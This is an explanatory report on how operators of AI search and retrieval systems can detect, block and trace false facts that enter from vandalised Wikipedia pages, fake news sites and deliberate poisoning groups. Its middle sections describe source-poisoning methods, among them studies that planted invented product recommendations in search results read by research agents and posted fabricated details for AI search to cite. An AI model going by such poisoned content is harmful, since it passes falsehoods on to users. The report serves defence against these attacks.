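A burst detector needs only a live feed of edits, which Wikipedia provides, but it misses false statements that other editors don't contest. For example, a single edit added the word "Nazism" to the California Republicans' article, where it stayed for a week. The detector also misses errors that don't come from a bad edit. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's panel showed the American writer Amy Wilentz as dead because Google's software had misread a mention of her father's death in her Wikipedia article.

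### Wikimedia's breaking-news flag

Wikimedia Enterprise sells a ready-made burst signal. Its *API Changelog* shows that it added the field "is_breaking_news" to its article data in May 2024. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *What is Breaking News*, the field marks new and likely "newsworthy" events while editors are writing about them across the language editions.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* describes the engineers' plan to detect breaking news by looking for spikes in editing. The prototype excluded pages with fewer than five edits and pages created or moved more than 24 hours earlier. Wikimedia Phabricator also lists a requirement for some supporting indication, such as a "Current" notice, which editors place on articles about unfolding events. The prototype kept a page marked as breaking news for 24 hours. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigation* explains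 that the software would otherwise have had to detect the end of the spike as well as its start.

Altman's biography was years old, so the prototype would have dropped it despite the 22 edits. The current rule may be broader, since Wikimedia Enterprise tells customers that the flag indicates high edit volatility and potentially frequent updates.

The flag is meant to get new articles to Wikimedia's customers sooner, not to detect hoaxes. A customer might reasonably load flagged articles first, but an operator worried about hoaxes should give them an extra check, because an invented disaster with five quick edits could also receive the flag. A missing flag doesn't mean that an established page is reliable. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* shows that Wikidata records don't include the flag at all.

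Wikimedia has tested similar methods on reader traffic. One method in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE5.5.3* compares a page's views in the last hour with the previous 97 hours, after adjusting for the rise and fall of Wikipedia's overall traffic through the day. The result is a z-score, which is the last hour's difference from the page's average divided by the page's usual variation. If the museum's article averages 100 views an hour and typically varies by 20, an hour with 400 views has a z-score of 15. One version reports 90 minutes late, and volunteers removed the first Altman edit sooner than that. Both a real death and a hoax would raise the score, so it is best used to decide which pages to check first.

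### Contradictions within a record

A consistency rule detects pairs of statements that can't both be true. Google's panel for Altman, for example, showed both a date of death and a current job, and onyxdigital wants systems not to display the two together. The rule requires no history or outside source, and software can apply it in a fraction of a second.

But real deaths also produce this contradiction. Steiner and colleagues estimated that news of a celebrity's death reaches Wikipedia in about five minutes or less, first as small changes such as an added date, then as more thorough edits. For a few minutes, the record of someone who has just died may contain both a date of death and a current job. A system that discarded every contradictory update would discard true ones, so it makes more sense to hold the new date and look for confirmation.

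A careful vandal can avoid the contradiction. The first Altman edit put the whole biography into the past tense, so a check of that revision alone might have found nothing wrong. The conflict appeared only in Google's panel. The edit that restored the death date at 12:39 seems to have changed less, so a rule would have been more likely to catch it.

Wikipedia's categories allow another check. Steiner and colleagues call an article's removal from the category "Living people" a strong sign that the person has died. If an article has a date of death but is still in that category, somebody has made only one of the two edits that a death requires.

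Rules that check fixed fields would miss the museum's false opening year of 1926, but the surrounding prose might reveal the error. If the article also mentions a fiftieth anniversary in 2012, the museum must have opened in 1962. A language model could look for conflicts like this, although it would find nothing if the article never mentioned an anniversary.

Some monitors check whether the text that the system retrieved supports its answer. *LatentAudit* (2026) describes one that does this by reading the language model's internal signals. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, it ranked them correctly about 91 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model and question set. Such a check could catch a mistake like the one about Wilentz, where the source was right and the software misread it. But it would approve "1926" if someone had vandalised the museum's page to give that year,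 because the answer would match the page.

### Disagreement between sources

Checking a second source can expose a false statement that is consistent with the rest of its page. An operator could have searched the major news agencies for an assassination in Seattle and presumably found nothing. Comparing language editions can also help. A vandal had changed the Spanish article on the fighter Conor McGregor, so comparing it with the English one might have shown the conflict.

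The absence of a news report means little at first, because a correct edit can appear before the news does. The first English Wikipedia edit after the Pope's resignation came at 10:58 UTC, a minute before Reuters announced it. But if the chief executive of a famous company had been assassinated 40 minutes ago, several news organisations would almost certainly have reported it. For an obscure person, even a week without reports proves nothing, because the press may never cover the death.

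Agreement between sources counts as extra evidence only if they are independent. Suppose two sources each get 2 percent of their dates wrong. If their errors are independent, both will get the same date wrong only 0.04 percent of the time. If one copies all its dates from the other, both will be wrong 2 percent of the time, and checking the second source adds nothing. Wikidata is therefore a weak check on Wikipedia, because it takes some of its data from Wikipedia.

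Sometimes a reference source cites a publication that repeated the source's own error. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. The Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from a university press later used the name. By 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker, the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence for the nickname. A program that counted sources would have found an encyclopedia, several newspapers and a book in agreement, although all of them apparently got the name from Breves's edit.

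Publication dates can help avoid this circularity. Wikipedia's history shows when a statement first appeared, and a source published before then can't have copied it from there. Randall noted that a search for "Brazilian aardvark" found no mention from before the edit. An operator could therefore ignore any supporting source newer than the statement on Wikipedia, such as last month's travel blog, and still count the museum's own brochure from 1990.

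The test doesn't work for breaking news, because every source is new. The operator has to ask where the information in each report came from. Ten articles that repeat one agency report count as one piece of evidence, while a police statement and an interview with a relative count as two. Onyxdigital gives an example from the day after the Altman hoax, when reports claimed that a vandal had edited a second AI executive's biography. The writer read six months of the biography's edits, found no false claim of death, and traced the story to a headline in the Indian edition of Business Insider.

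### Repeated test questions

Besides checking the source, an operator can monitor the system's answers by asking it the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the results. This can reveal a false fact wherever it came from, including an old copy that no longer matches the source.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of test questions after a change to the model, the prompts or the search ranking, or a major update to the documents. The results are compared with earlier ones to find new factual errors, ignoring differences in wording. An operator that uses Wikipedia would also need to run the questions on a schedule, because a vandal's change to a single year in an article would be too small to trigger the test.

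Some answers will change on every run for harmless reasons, such as a new museum director. The operator therefore needs a way to tell an ordinary number of changes from an unusual one. A standard method is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each run, software updates a score S:

S = max(0, previous S + count − expected − slack)

The *count* is the number of answers that changed since the previous run, and *expected* is the usual number. The *slack* is an allowance for small, harmless increases. An alarm goes off when S reaches a limit. With 2 expected changes, a slack of 1 and a limit of 5, three runs might go like this:

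| Run | Changed answers | Calculation | S | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 | 6 | Yes |

Smaller increases also add up in the score. Three runs with five changes each would raise S from 0 to 2, then 4, then 6, and set off the alarm, although no single increase was large. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period can't lower it so far that a later problem could go undetected.

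Raising the limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. If harmless changes occur independently and average two per run (a Poisson distribution), the settings above give a false alarm about once every 190 runs. That is roughly twice a year with daily tests, or once every eight days with hourly ones.

The method depends on a good estimate of the expected count. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), a 400-question audit, points out that a language model may reword its answer or even give a different one when nothing in the index has changed. The estimate should be based on how often that happens, which an operator can measure by running the questions several times against the same copy of the index.

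Web search results also change over time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated 2,000 questions on two well-known question sets after about three months. Ignoring order, the overlap between the old and new top three pages averaged 0.47 on one set and 0.40 on the other, where 1 means all three pages match and 0.5 means two do. The study's error rates stayed within its target, so an alarm for every new page in the results would mostly flag harmless changes.

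The operator also has to rule out a change in the model. *Re:CAP* (2026), a method for auditing retrieval, first measures how much the scores vary when everything stays fixed. A larger change in scores suggests that retrieval has changed, for example through a refreshed index or a different collection of documents. After a model upgrade, the operator has to measure the normal variation again.

Providers may change a model without telling their customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tested 53 model services daily for 23 days and identified lasting changes in eight. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checks for changes by tracking the probabilities a model gives to its next word, at an estimated cost of 14 cents a year for hourly tests of one model. If such a check finds no change in the model on the day an alarm goes off, the sources are the more likely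 cause.

### An alarm for each person or topic

One corrupted fact can easily go unnoticed in a total over many questions. Suppose the operator has 1,000 test questions, one of them about the museum's opening year. A vandal changes the year, and the number of answers that changed since the previous run rises from 2 to 3. The expected changes and the slack add up to exactly 3, so S stays at 0. On the next run the system gives the same false year, which doesn't count as a change, and the count goes back to 2.

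Overall accuracy can also hide the error. *Same Agent, Different Answers* notes that an index update can repair some answers and damage others, so the dashboard shows no problem even though different questions now get the wrong facts. If an update corrects a footballer's age but corrupts the museum's opening year, the percentage of correct answers stays the same.

The operator therefore needs a separate score for each person or topic. Suppose ten of the 1,000 questions concern the museum, and the false year changes five of those answers. With two ordinary changes elsewhere, the total count is 7 and the overall score reaches only 4, below its limit of 5. If the museum's own score has 0.1 expected changes, a slack of 0.4 and a limit of 2, it reaches 4.5 and sets off an alarm immediately. For a fact that should almost never change, such as a date of birth, one changed answer is enough reason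 to check. The operator should also compare each answer with an approved one, so that a false answer doesn't become the baseline for later comparisons once it has appeared.

Scoring each topic separately produces more false alarms. If each topic gave one false alarm in every 190 daily runs, an operator following 10,000 topics would get about 53 a day. The operator could raise the alarm threshold for unimportant topics, or alert staff only when there is another warning sign on the same page, such as a burst of edits.

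Test questions cover only facts that somebody thought to ask about, and they can miss brief errors. A daily test of a system that reads pages live has about a 3 percent chance of falling within a 42-minute hoax. An answer cache can also hide errors by returning an old correct answer when the index behind it is already wrong, so the operator should run each question both with and without the cache.

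### False alarm rates in recent research

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as change-point detection, the branch of statistics that includes Page's method. It warns that dependence between successive exchanges with a model can complicate the usual calculations. Such dependence also weakens the estimate of one false alarm in 190 runs, because a single update can alter many answers at once.

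Tests on retrieval systems are few and small. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a retrieval system's errors exceed an allowance. The researchers tried it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and changed the subjects of the questions partway through. These are the shares of simulated runs on DBpedia, a collection of facts taken from Wikipedia, that ended in an alarm:

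| Change in the questions | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Sudden | 100% |
| Gradual | 67% |
| Periodic | 33% |

The false alarm rate was zero. However, in a separate test with a sudden change, the monitor raised an alarm in only 5 of 15 runs, so the 100 percent figure is fragile. The monitor almost never raised an alarm on AG News, a collection of news articles, which may have been correct because errors there stayed well below the allowance. The experiment also changed what people asked about while the facts stayed the same, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a false date.

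*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested Page's approach on customer-service messages to the American cable company Comcast. The monitor tracked how often a stored answer would have been correct for a new, similar question. A sequential test raised an alarm at message 664 of 1,106, and a simpler comparison of eight blocks of messages flagged the same stretch. The monitor needs a label for every message showing whether the stored answer would be correct, so an operator whose labels came from the vandalised page would mark the false answer as correct.

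As with map edits, a detector can look far better in a test than it would in everyday use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97 to 99 percent of its flags were right, but 87 percent of the AI agent runs in its test were failures. Its main threshold wrongly flags 10 percent of good runs. If only 1 percent of runs failed, it would give about ten false alarms for every real failure, even if it caught every failure.

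Operators appear to have published no false alarm rates for factual monitoring in live systems. An operator can still test its own alarms by putting a false year into a private copy of its index. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) used a similar technique, making 11 kinds of deliberate change to documents, and found failures that did not show up in a common set of quality scores. In that study, a system passes if its answer follows a changed fact, whereas an operator's alarm passes if it goes off when this happens.

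### User reports

People on X and Reddit noticed that Google's panel falsely listed Altman as dead before Google acknowledged the error. Users, including the person a panel describes, can recognise errors that no one wrote a test for. According to 凤凰网, Google manually removes reported information that breaks its policies.

Reports arrive only after users have seen the error. Few will concern obscure subjects, so operators should check even a single report about one. For famous people, operators can apply the cumulative sum to the number of reports about each statement, which would separate a sudden problem from the usual low number of complaints.

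A report of an error can also be mistaken or malicious. If a single report were enough to change an answer, a vandal could report a true date as false without having to edit Wikipedia. A report should instead trigger a check of the answer against the source and at least one independent record.

Error reports are useless if nobody reads them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, describe an unannounced halt in edit review at Grokipedia, the machine-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. An operator can guard against a similar failure by regularly reporting a planted error and timing how long the report takes to reach a person.

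## Blocking, replacing or down-weighting a source

Staff can withhold an answer once they confirm that it is false, even if they don't yet know the correct answer or how many other pages are wrong.

### From one fact to no answer

The table lists the options from narrow to broad, using the example of the invented museum whose Wikipedia article gives 1926 instead of 1962. The speeds are for an operator that has already built each control.

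| Action | How soon it works | What it stops | Correct information it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress one fact | At once in a database field, more slowly in text | The false opening year | Almost none |
| Freeze the page at its last known good version | Minutes, if the operator kept that version | All later bad edits to the article | All later true updates, such as a new ticket price |
| Block the page | From the next question | Everything false in the article | Everything true in the article |
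| Block the site | From the next question | Every false statement on Wikipedia | Every other Wikipedia article |
| Switch to another source | From the next question if a replacement is ready, otherwise days or weeks | Errors that the replacement doesn't share | Whatever only Wikipedia covers |
| Decline to answer | From the next question | Any false answer about the museum, whatever its source | Every correct answer about the museum |

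An operator can also block part of a site, such as one Reddit community or every page that a hijacked account has edited. These controls have to cover the answer cache as well as the index.

Suppressing a claim is simple in a structured database, where software can blank one field. Google did this in 2018, when it removed the ideology from its panel for the California Republican Party. Text is harder, because it can repeat a claim in different words. A vandalised article that falsely dates a museum to 1926 might also call it "nearly a century old". A filter that removed passages containing "1926" would miss that sentence and might delete a true one about a ship launched in 1926. The operator could instead check each draft answer about the museum against a short list of suppressed claims, which would slow down only those answers.

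Freezing a page keeps most of its information but gets riskier with time. If a museum closes after a flood, a frozen article will still say the museum is open.

Declining to answer can mislead people. In 2025, users noticed that Google showed no AI summary for some searches about Donald Trump's health. Google replied that it doesn't show these summaries for every search and may show links instead on topics such as current events. According to IBTimes UK (2025), the missing summaries fuelled conspiracy theories that Google was hiding something. A short notice that says the operator is checking a disputed claim, but doesn't repeat the claim, might reduce this suspicion.

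### Siri's answers about Donald Trump, November 2018

On Thanksgiving Day in 2018, some people who asked Siri who Donald Trump was, or how old he was, saw a picture of a penis instead of his photograph. Three accounts had been adding the picture to Trump's Wikipedia article while other editors removed it. A Wikipedia administrator wrote to iMore that this lasted about 2 hours and 5 minutes.

Griffin (2018), in *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image*, points out that Wikipedia's article on Donald Trump was already protected against edits by the general public. The vandals seem to have got around this by using other people's accounts. Wikimedia's stewards, volunteers with powers across all its sites, locked two of the three accounts involved as compromised. Siri's answers changed as the article did. Gizmodo's staff asked about Trump's age several times and got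 the explicit image only on some attempts.

A USA Today reporter reproduced the problem on Thursday evening (*Don't ask Siri about Donald Trump today*, 2018). Later that day, Apple stopped showing images with Siri's answers about Trump. Asking who Trump was returned a list of web links, and asking his age returned a text answer from Wolfram Alpha, a service that computes answers from its own data. KHOU, a Houston television station, reported that Apple had fixed the answer by Friday morning. Griffin also reported, in an article published at 12:46 GMT that day, that Siri was showing Trump's photograph again, so the restricted answers lasted less than a day.

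Apple had switched sources and suppressed images, but apparently only for questions about one person. USA Today found that Siri still gave normal pages and pictures for Barack Obama and George W. Bush. Blocking all of Wikipedia would also have stopped the picture, but it would have removed Siri's answers about many other subjects.

Apple made the change on a public holiday, when its US offices were closed, so someone on duty must have had the authority to make it and a control ready to use. The company did not immediately comment, and the press accounts don't include when it first learned of the problem, so its response time can't be measured.

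The switch to web links may not have been completely safe either. Gizmodo mentions a Twitter user who saw the same picture when searching for Trump's name in Safari, Apple's web browser. Before relying on a replacement, an operator should check that it doesn't take its content from the failed source.

### What a broad block costs

Suppose a site has 10,000 pages, people ask about each page equally often, and one page is bad. Blocking the whole site prevents one false answer for every 9,999 correct answers it removes. That would be worthwhile only if a false answer did more than 9,999 times as much harm as a missing one. Blocking the bad page prevents the same false answers and leaves the other 9,999 pages available.

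Blocking a site loses fewer correct answers when a replacement source is available. If the replacement can correctly answer 90 percent of the questions, blocking the site loses about 1,000 correct answers for each false one it prevents. Blocking only the bad page loses far fewer, so once staff know which page is bad, they have no reason to block the whole site.

The calculation changes while they don't know. Suppose the operator learns that someone has hijacked an account with wide editing rights. Staff think there is a 90 percent chance that only one page is bad and a 10 percent chance that 5,000 are. The expected number of bad pages is:

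0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5,000 ≈ 501

Blocking a site with about 9,499 good pages and 501 bad ones would remove about 19 good pages for each bad one. Staff should block the site if it gives doses of medicines, because a false answer could easily be more than 19 times as harmful as no answer, but they probably shouldn't if it gives the opening years of museums.

An hour later, someone gets the account's full list of edits and finds that it touched 40 pages. The operator can now keep those 40 blocked and unblock the other 9,960. A broad block should therefore last only as long as it takes to find the damage, and staff should start looking as soon as they impose it.

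### Who may order a block, and when it ends

Suppressing one fact costs so little that anyone on duty should be able to do it alone. A site block costs much more, but making staff wait for a manager's approval could leave thousands of users with false answers. One solution is to let one person start a broad block and require a second person to confirm it soon afterwards, as in this invented schedule:

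| Action | Who can start it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress a fact, or freeze or block a page | Anyone on duty | A reviewer checks the source within 24 hours |
| Decline to answer on one subject | Anyone on duty | A second person confirms it within an hour and reviews it every four hours |
| Block a site or switch sources for all users | The senior person on duty | A second person confirms it within an hour, and it ends after four hours unless both renew it |

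Lifting a block early should also require approval from two people. In the 2018 Mapbox incident, one reviewer mistakenly approved a vandalised map label, which overrode its quarantine.

Wikipedia restricted editing of Trump's article to administrators until 24 November. One administrator told iMore they expected a longer restriction if the vandalism resumed. An AI operator can likewise block a source briefly at first, then for longer if the problem recurs.

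But blocks shouldn't all end the same way. It makes sense for a site block to lapse if nobody reviews it, leaving blocks only on the pages known to be bad. A suppressed fact should stay suppressed until someone has checked the source, because if the suppression ended automatically while the article still read 1926, users would see the false year again.

### DuckDuckGo and the rabies hoax, June 2026

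DuckDuckGo's Search Assist writes short answers that appear with the search engine's ordinary results. In June 2026 it produced one stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June.

The story grew out of a joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June, according to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide). Many of its posts mourned Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died of rabies. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes a post claiming that Vance had infected Trump after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised Trump that the bite would give him superpowers.

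A website called WKNA49, which looked like a local broadcaster's, published the hoax as news. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist cited this article alongside an unrelated ABC News report. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI, and says its story appeared to corroborate the hoax. The site looked convincing enough that Tom's Guide called it "an official news channel" in an article explaining the hoax.

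Gizmodo covered the false answer on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. The reports don't establish when the answer first appeared, so it could have been visible for anywhere from hours to more than two weeks.

DuckDuckGo responded that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It fixed the result and planned updates, and Tom's Guide confirmed that the false answer had gone. "Fixed" could mean that staff suppressed the claim, blocked WKNA49 or excluded r/poisonai, and these would have different effects:

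- **Suppressing Trump's death** would have removed the worst statement at once, but the same answer also described Vance as dead, so staff would have needed to suppress that too.
- **Blocking r/poisonai** would have removed the original posts and left the WKNA49 article, which was the page that the answer cited.
- **Blocking WKNA49** would have removed that article and probably very little of value, but another fake site could copy the story the next day.
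- **Blocking Reddit** would have left the WKNA49 article in place and removed millions of unrelated discussions.

The first and third together look like the best immediate response. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, similarly told Gray that one group's poisoning doesn't make the rest of Reddit's information unhelpful to AI. Reddit told Gray that its recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20 percent. Those figures don't show how many false posts remain, and r/poisonai's jokes are open enough that a spam filter may not be designed to catch them.

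Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, argues that the error wasn't entirely the company's fault, because its AI tools run on models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This is a weak defence. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes its answer from what it finds. Whoever selects the pages can therefore exclude WKNA49, whichever model writes the text. Each answer links to only one or two sources, according to the same help pages, so one fabricated article can easily decide the answer.

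### How much AI search relies on sites anyone can write to

Blocking every site that accepts public contributions would stop many hoaxes like this one. Two studies from 2026 help estimate what else it would remove.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten Chinese and English-language AI search services in March. The questions covered products, technical details, news and personal experience. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. On average, 8.2 of the ten sites that each service cited most allowed ordinary people to publish. The team then tried to open new accounts on 22 publishing platforms, and 15 had low or moderate barriers to both joining and posting.

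The team next tested whether new posts would appear in the services' answers. It published 27 articles containing invented details that it could recognise later, then questioned all ten services daily. Over the first week, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles, and 7.5 percent repeated an invented detail. Eight services cited articles about a made-up concept that had never appeared on the web, but only three cited articles on a subject that was already widely discussed.

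These results suggest that low-quality posts are most dangerous when there is little else to retrieve. They don't show how easily someone could change an answer about a well-documented fact, such as whether the US president is alive, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that they do.

The team deleted its articles after 11 days and kept questioning the AI services for another four days. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese service, cited the deleted material throughout those four days, and several others did so occasionally. Ask Astro, the support chatbot, had the same weakness.

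How much a service loses by blocking a site also varies. Wikipedia was ChatGPT's most-cited site but supplied 3.2 percent of its citations. Baijiahao, a Chinese publishing platform, supplied one in five of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin. The loss is smaller than these shares suggest where another page could support the same answer, and larger where the blocked site was the only useful source.

In a May 2026 study of deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues found that user-written pages made up about a fifth of what the agents retrieved. They also tested the danger of corrupted pages and the remedy. Their software intercepted search results on their way to three open-source agents and added a short recommendation for an invented product or service to one frequently retrieved page, without altering any live website.

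The altered page came up in 57 to 76 percent of runs. When it did, 38 to 51 percent of the reports mentioned the invented product or service. Across all runs, the mention rate was 22 to 37 percent. The questions were on topics where people often seek advice from strangers, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a restaurant, so these rates shouldn't be applied to questions about dates and names.

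The researchers then blocked eight user-written sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, for one of the agents, Co-STORM:

| Average per question | No block | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |

The agent did not search further to replace the missing pages, so it worked from 18 percent fewer pages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking harms quality, but the measured drop was only 0.04 points. Another language model assigned the scores, and they suspect that these mostly reflect how well the report is written and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible but untested. On the published numbers, temporarily blocking these sites would do little visible harm to this agent's reports.

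OpenAI's Deep Research already seems to work almost without user-written pages. Only three of its 748 citations in the study pointed to them, a far smaller share than for Google's Gemini Deep Research. The difference could come from a blocklist, the search results or how OpenAI's system selects sources.

An alternative to blocking is to have a language model screen each user-written passage before the agent reads it. The study reports that this adds 7 to 11 percent more model calls, or 33 to 61 percent if the model screens every page, but it gives no accuracy figure. A simpler filter that looked for unnatural wording would have made things worse, because the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts.

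### Limiting any one source's influence

An operator can limit how much a source affects the answer instead of removing it. In RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, the language model answers the question several times, each time using only one retrieved passage or small group of passages. Software then combines the answers, keeping only content that enough of them share.

Suppose the system retrieves five passages about the museum from five sites, and a vandal has changed one. The model answers separately from each passage. Four answers give 1962 and one gives 1926, so the system answers 1962. The false passage can change only the answer based on it, however long or persuasive it is. Xiang and colleagues could therefore prove a minimum accuracy for a given set of questions, provided the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of passages. The drawback is that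 the model has to run several times for each question.

TrustRAG (2025), from Zhou, Lee and colleagues, first groups the passages by similarity and removes very close matches, because planted texts often resemble each other. The language model then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and resolves conflicts. The first step does nothing against a single vandalised page, which has no near-copies. The second could help with the museum if the model learned the year 1962 in training. But it favours whatever was true when training ended, so with news it could reject a true report of a president's death as well as a hoax.

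Another 2025 method, ReliabilityRAG, searches for a large set of retrieved documents that don't contradict each other, giving priority to those ranked as more reliable. Shen, Imana and colleagues, who developed it, report that it resists attacks better than earlier methods and produces better long answers, which earlier methods handled badly. But giving priority to highly ranked documents helps the vandal if the system ranks the corrupted page highest, as it may well do with a Wikipedia article.

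Limiting a source's share of the text works less well than limiting its votes, because one sentence that directly answers the question can matter more than thousands of words that don't. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues placed the invented recommendation at the end of full Reddit threads, where it made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of the text the agents retrieved. The reports still mentioned it in 30 to 53 percent of the runs that included an altered thread.

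All the voting methods need several sources that give the answer independently, so they fail when there is only one authoritative source. If only the museum's own website gives its ticket price, a system that requires two votes will never give the price, even when the website is correct. The operator could accept a single vote instead, but that gives no protection if someone hacks the website.

Voting can also override an authoritative source that is correct. When the museum announces a new director, its website may give the new name while four older pages still give the previous one. A majority vote would return the old name until enough of those pages were updated. The operator would do better to trust the museum's website on its staff and prices, and to compare sources on facts that many people have recorded, such as the opening year.

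Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much each site can contribute to an answer, but they haven't tested this and warn that it could worsen answers to narrow questions that depend on specialised sources. The limit is therefore best suited to popular subjects, where a false post already competes with the most other sources.

### Source ratings and lasting blocklists

An operator that wants a permanent blocklist might start with English Wikipedia's Perennial Sources list, which ranks publications by reliability and summarises many years of discussion among editors about which ones they can cite. According to Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org*, which describes a project to extend this work, even the English list ranks only a few hundred websites and is hard for software to read, and only a handful of other languages have one.

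WikiSignals returns data on more than 70,000 websites, including traffic rank, registration date and reliability ratings from inside and outside Wikipedia. An operator could use a recent registration date as a reason to check a site that claims to be a local broadcaster before citing it. But WikiSignals covers only a tiny part of the web, and a missing rating means only that nobody has assessed the site.

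The ratings are also meant to help editors decide what to cite in an encyclopedia, which is a different decision from the AI operator's. For example, Wikipedia doesn't accept its own articles as sources because anyone can edit them, so an operator that followed the same rule would have to block Wikipedia.

A rating for a whole site doesn't show which of its pages are unreliable. The Independent repeated the invented name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, but that one mistake would be a poor reason to exclude the newspaper. Reliability may also depend on the subject. English Wikipedia, for example, has rated Fox News separately for politics and for other news.

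People dispute these judgements. When English Wikipedia's editors voted in 2017 to restrict the use of the Daily Mail, the newspaper condemned the decision as politically motivated. AI operators also have commercial interests. Liu and colleagues found that 24.4 percent of Wenxin's citations went to sites owned by its parent company, Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from other services. Baidu may simply have better access to its own sites, so this doesn't prove deliberate favouritism, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for a public record of which sites an operator blocks and why, and for a way to appeal.

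A lasting block deprives some users of more useful information than others. STORM, one of the three agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, retrieved 48 user-written pages that each came up for at least two questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription, but only one such page for weight-loss supplements. Blocking Reddit and similar sites would hardly affect the supplement answers, but it would remove much of the advice from people who had tried to cancel.

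Blocklists go out of date as sources change. A permanent block on Trump's Wikipedia article after the 2018 vandalism would have excluded a page that volunteers repaired the same day. A list of known bad sites also misses any created after the list was written. Zhang and colleagues add that a fixed list misses other sites that the public can edit and ordinary sites that attackers have broken into.

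A lasting block best suits a site like WKNA49, if its other stories are also fabricated, because blocking it would remove almost no correct information. The operator should still recheck the site occasionally, since a web address can change owners. For Wikipedia, Reddit and other large sites where nearly all pages are unaffected, the operator should block individual pages or communities and review each block.

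## Tracing a wrong answer to the text that caused it

An operator can only block a page after finding out which page is at fault, and also needs to know which earlier answers used it. If the system records which pages it used for each answer, the operator can find both with a database search.

### Logging the revisions behind each answer

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record suitable for tracing a wrong answer. It saves the list of passages it retrieved, the ones it put into the prompt (the full text that the model receives), the prompt itself and the reply, without extra calls to the model. The record identifies documents but not page revisions. An operator that relies on Wikipedia needs both, because an edit can make a correct page wrong within minutes.

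Here is an invented record with revisions added:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Answer number | 58213 |
| Time | 14 May, 10:07 UTC |
| Question | When did the Calder Bay Maritime Museum open? |
| Answer | 1926 |
| Passages in the prompt | Wikipedia, "Calder Bay Maritime Museum", revision 7712; tourist board page, downloaded 2 May |
| Retrieved but left out | Wikipedia, "Calder Bay", revision 7390 |
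| Earlier answer reused | None |
| Model version | 4.1 |

Suppose the article's history shows that a vandal changed the year in revision 7712, someone fixed a comma in revision 7715, and a volunteer restored 1962 in revision 7719. The wrong year is in both 7712 and 7715, so the operator searches for both:

```
SELECT answer_number, question, answer
FROM answer_log
WHERE page = 'Calder Bay Maritime Museum'
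  AND revision IN (7712, 7715)
  AND in_prompt = TRUE
```

The search returns four answers:

| Answer number | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 58213 | When did the museum open? | 1926 |
| 58240 | How much is a ticket? | £9 |
| 58262 | Is the museum older than the 1950 lighthouse? | Yes |
| 58301 | What year did the museum open? | 1962 |

Answers 58213 and 58262 are wrong. A search of past answers for "1926" would have found only the first.

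When the system reuses a cached answer, it retrieves nothing new, so the record has to include the ID of the earlier answer. The operator can then run a second search for every reuse of answers 58213 and 58262. For the many websites that don't number their revisions, the log can store the download time and a hash, which is a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does.

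### Whether a retrieved passage caused the error

The log records which passages the model received, but not which ones affected its answer. The model had the vandalised passage when it gave the correct ticket price, and again when it gave the correct opening year, presumably from the tourist board's page. Cui and Liu point out that a passage can also support a wrong answer without causing it, since several passages may contain the same false claim.

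A more direct test is to remove the suspect passage and run the question again. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) does this, keeping the other passages in their original order and adding no replacements. If the false answer disappears, it depended on the removed text. The test needs several runs because the model's answers ordinarily vary.

Removing one passage at a time can miss a passage that caused the wrong answer. If the Wikipedia article and a travel blog both give the wrong year, 1926, the model may still answer 1926 when either one is removed. The operator also has to remove both together and compare the result with removing each alone.

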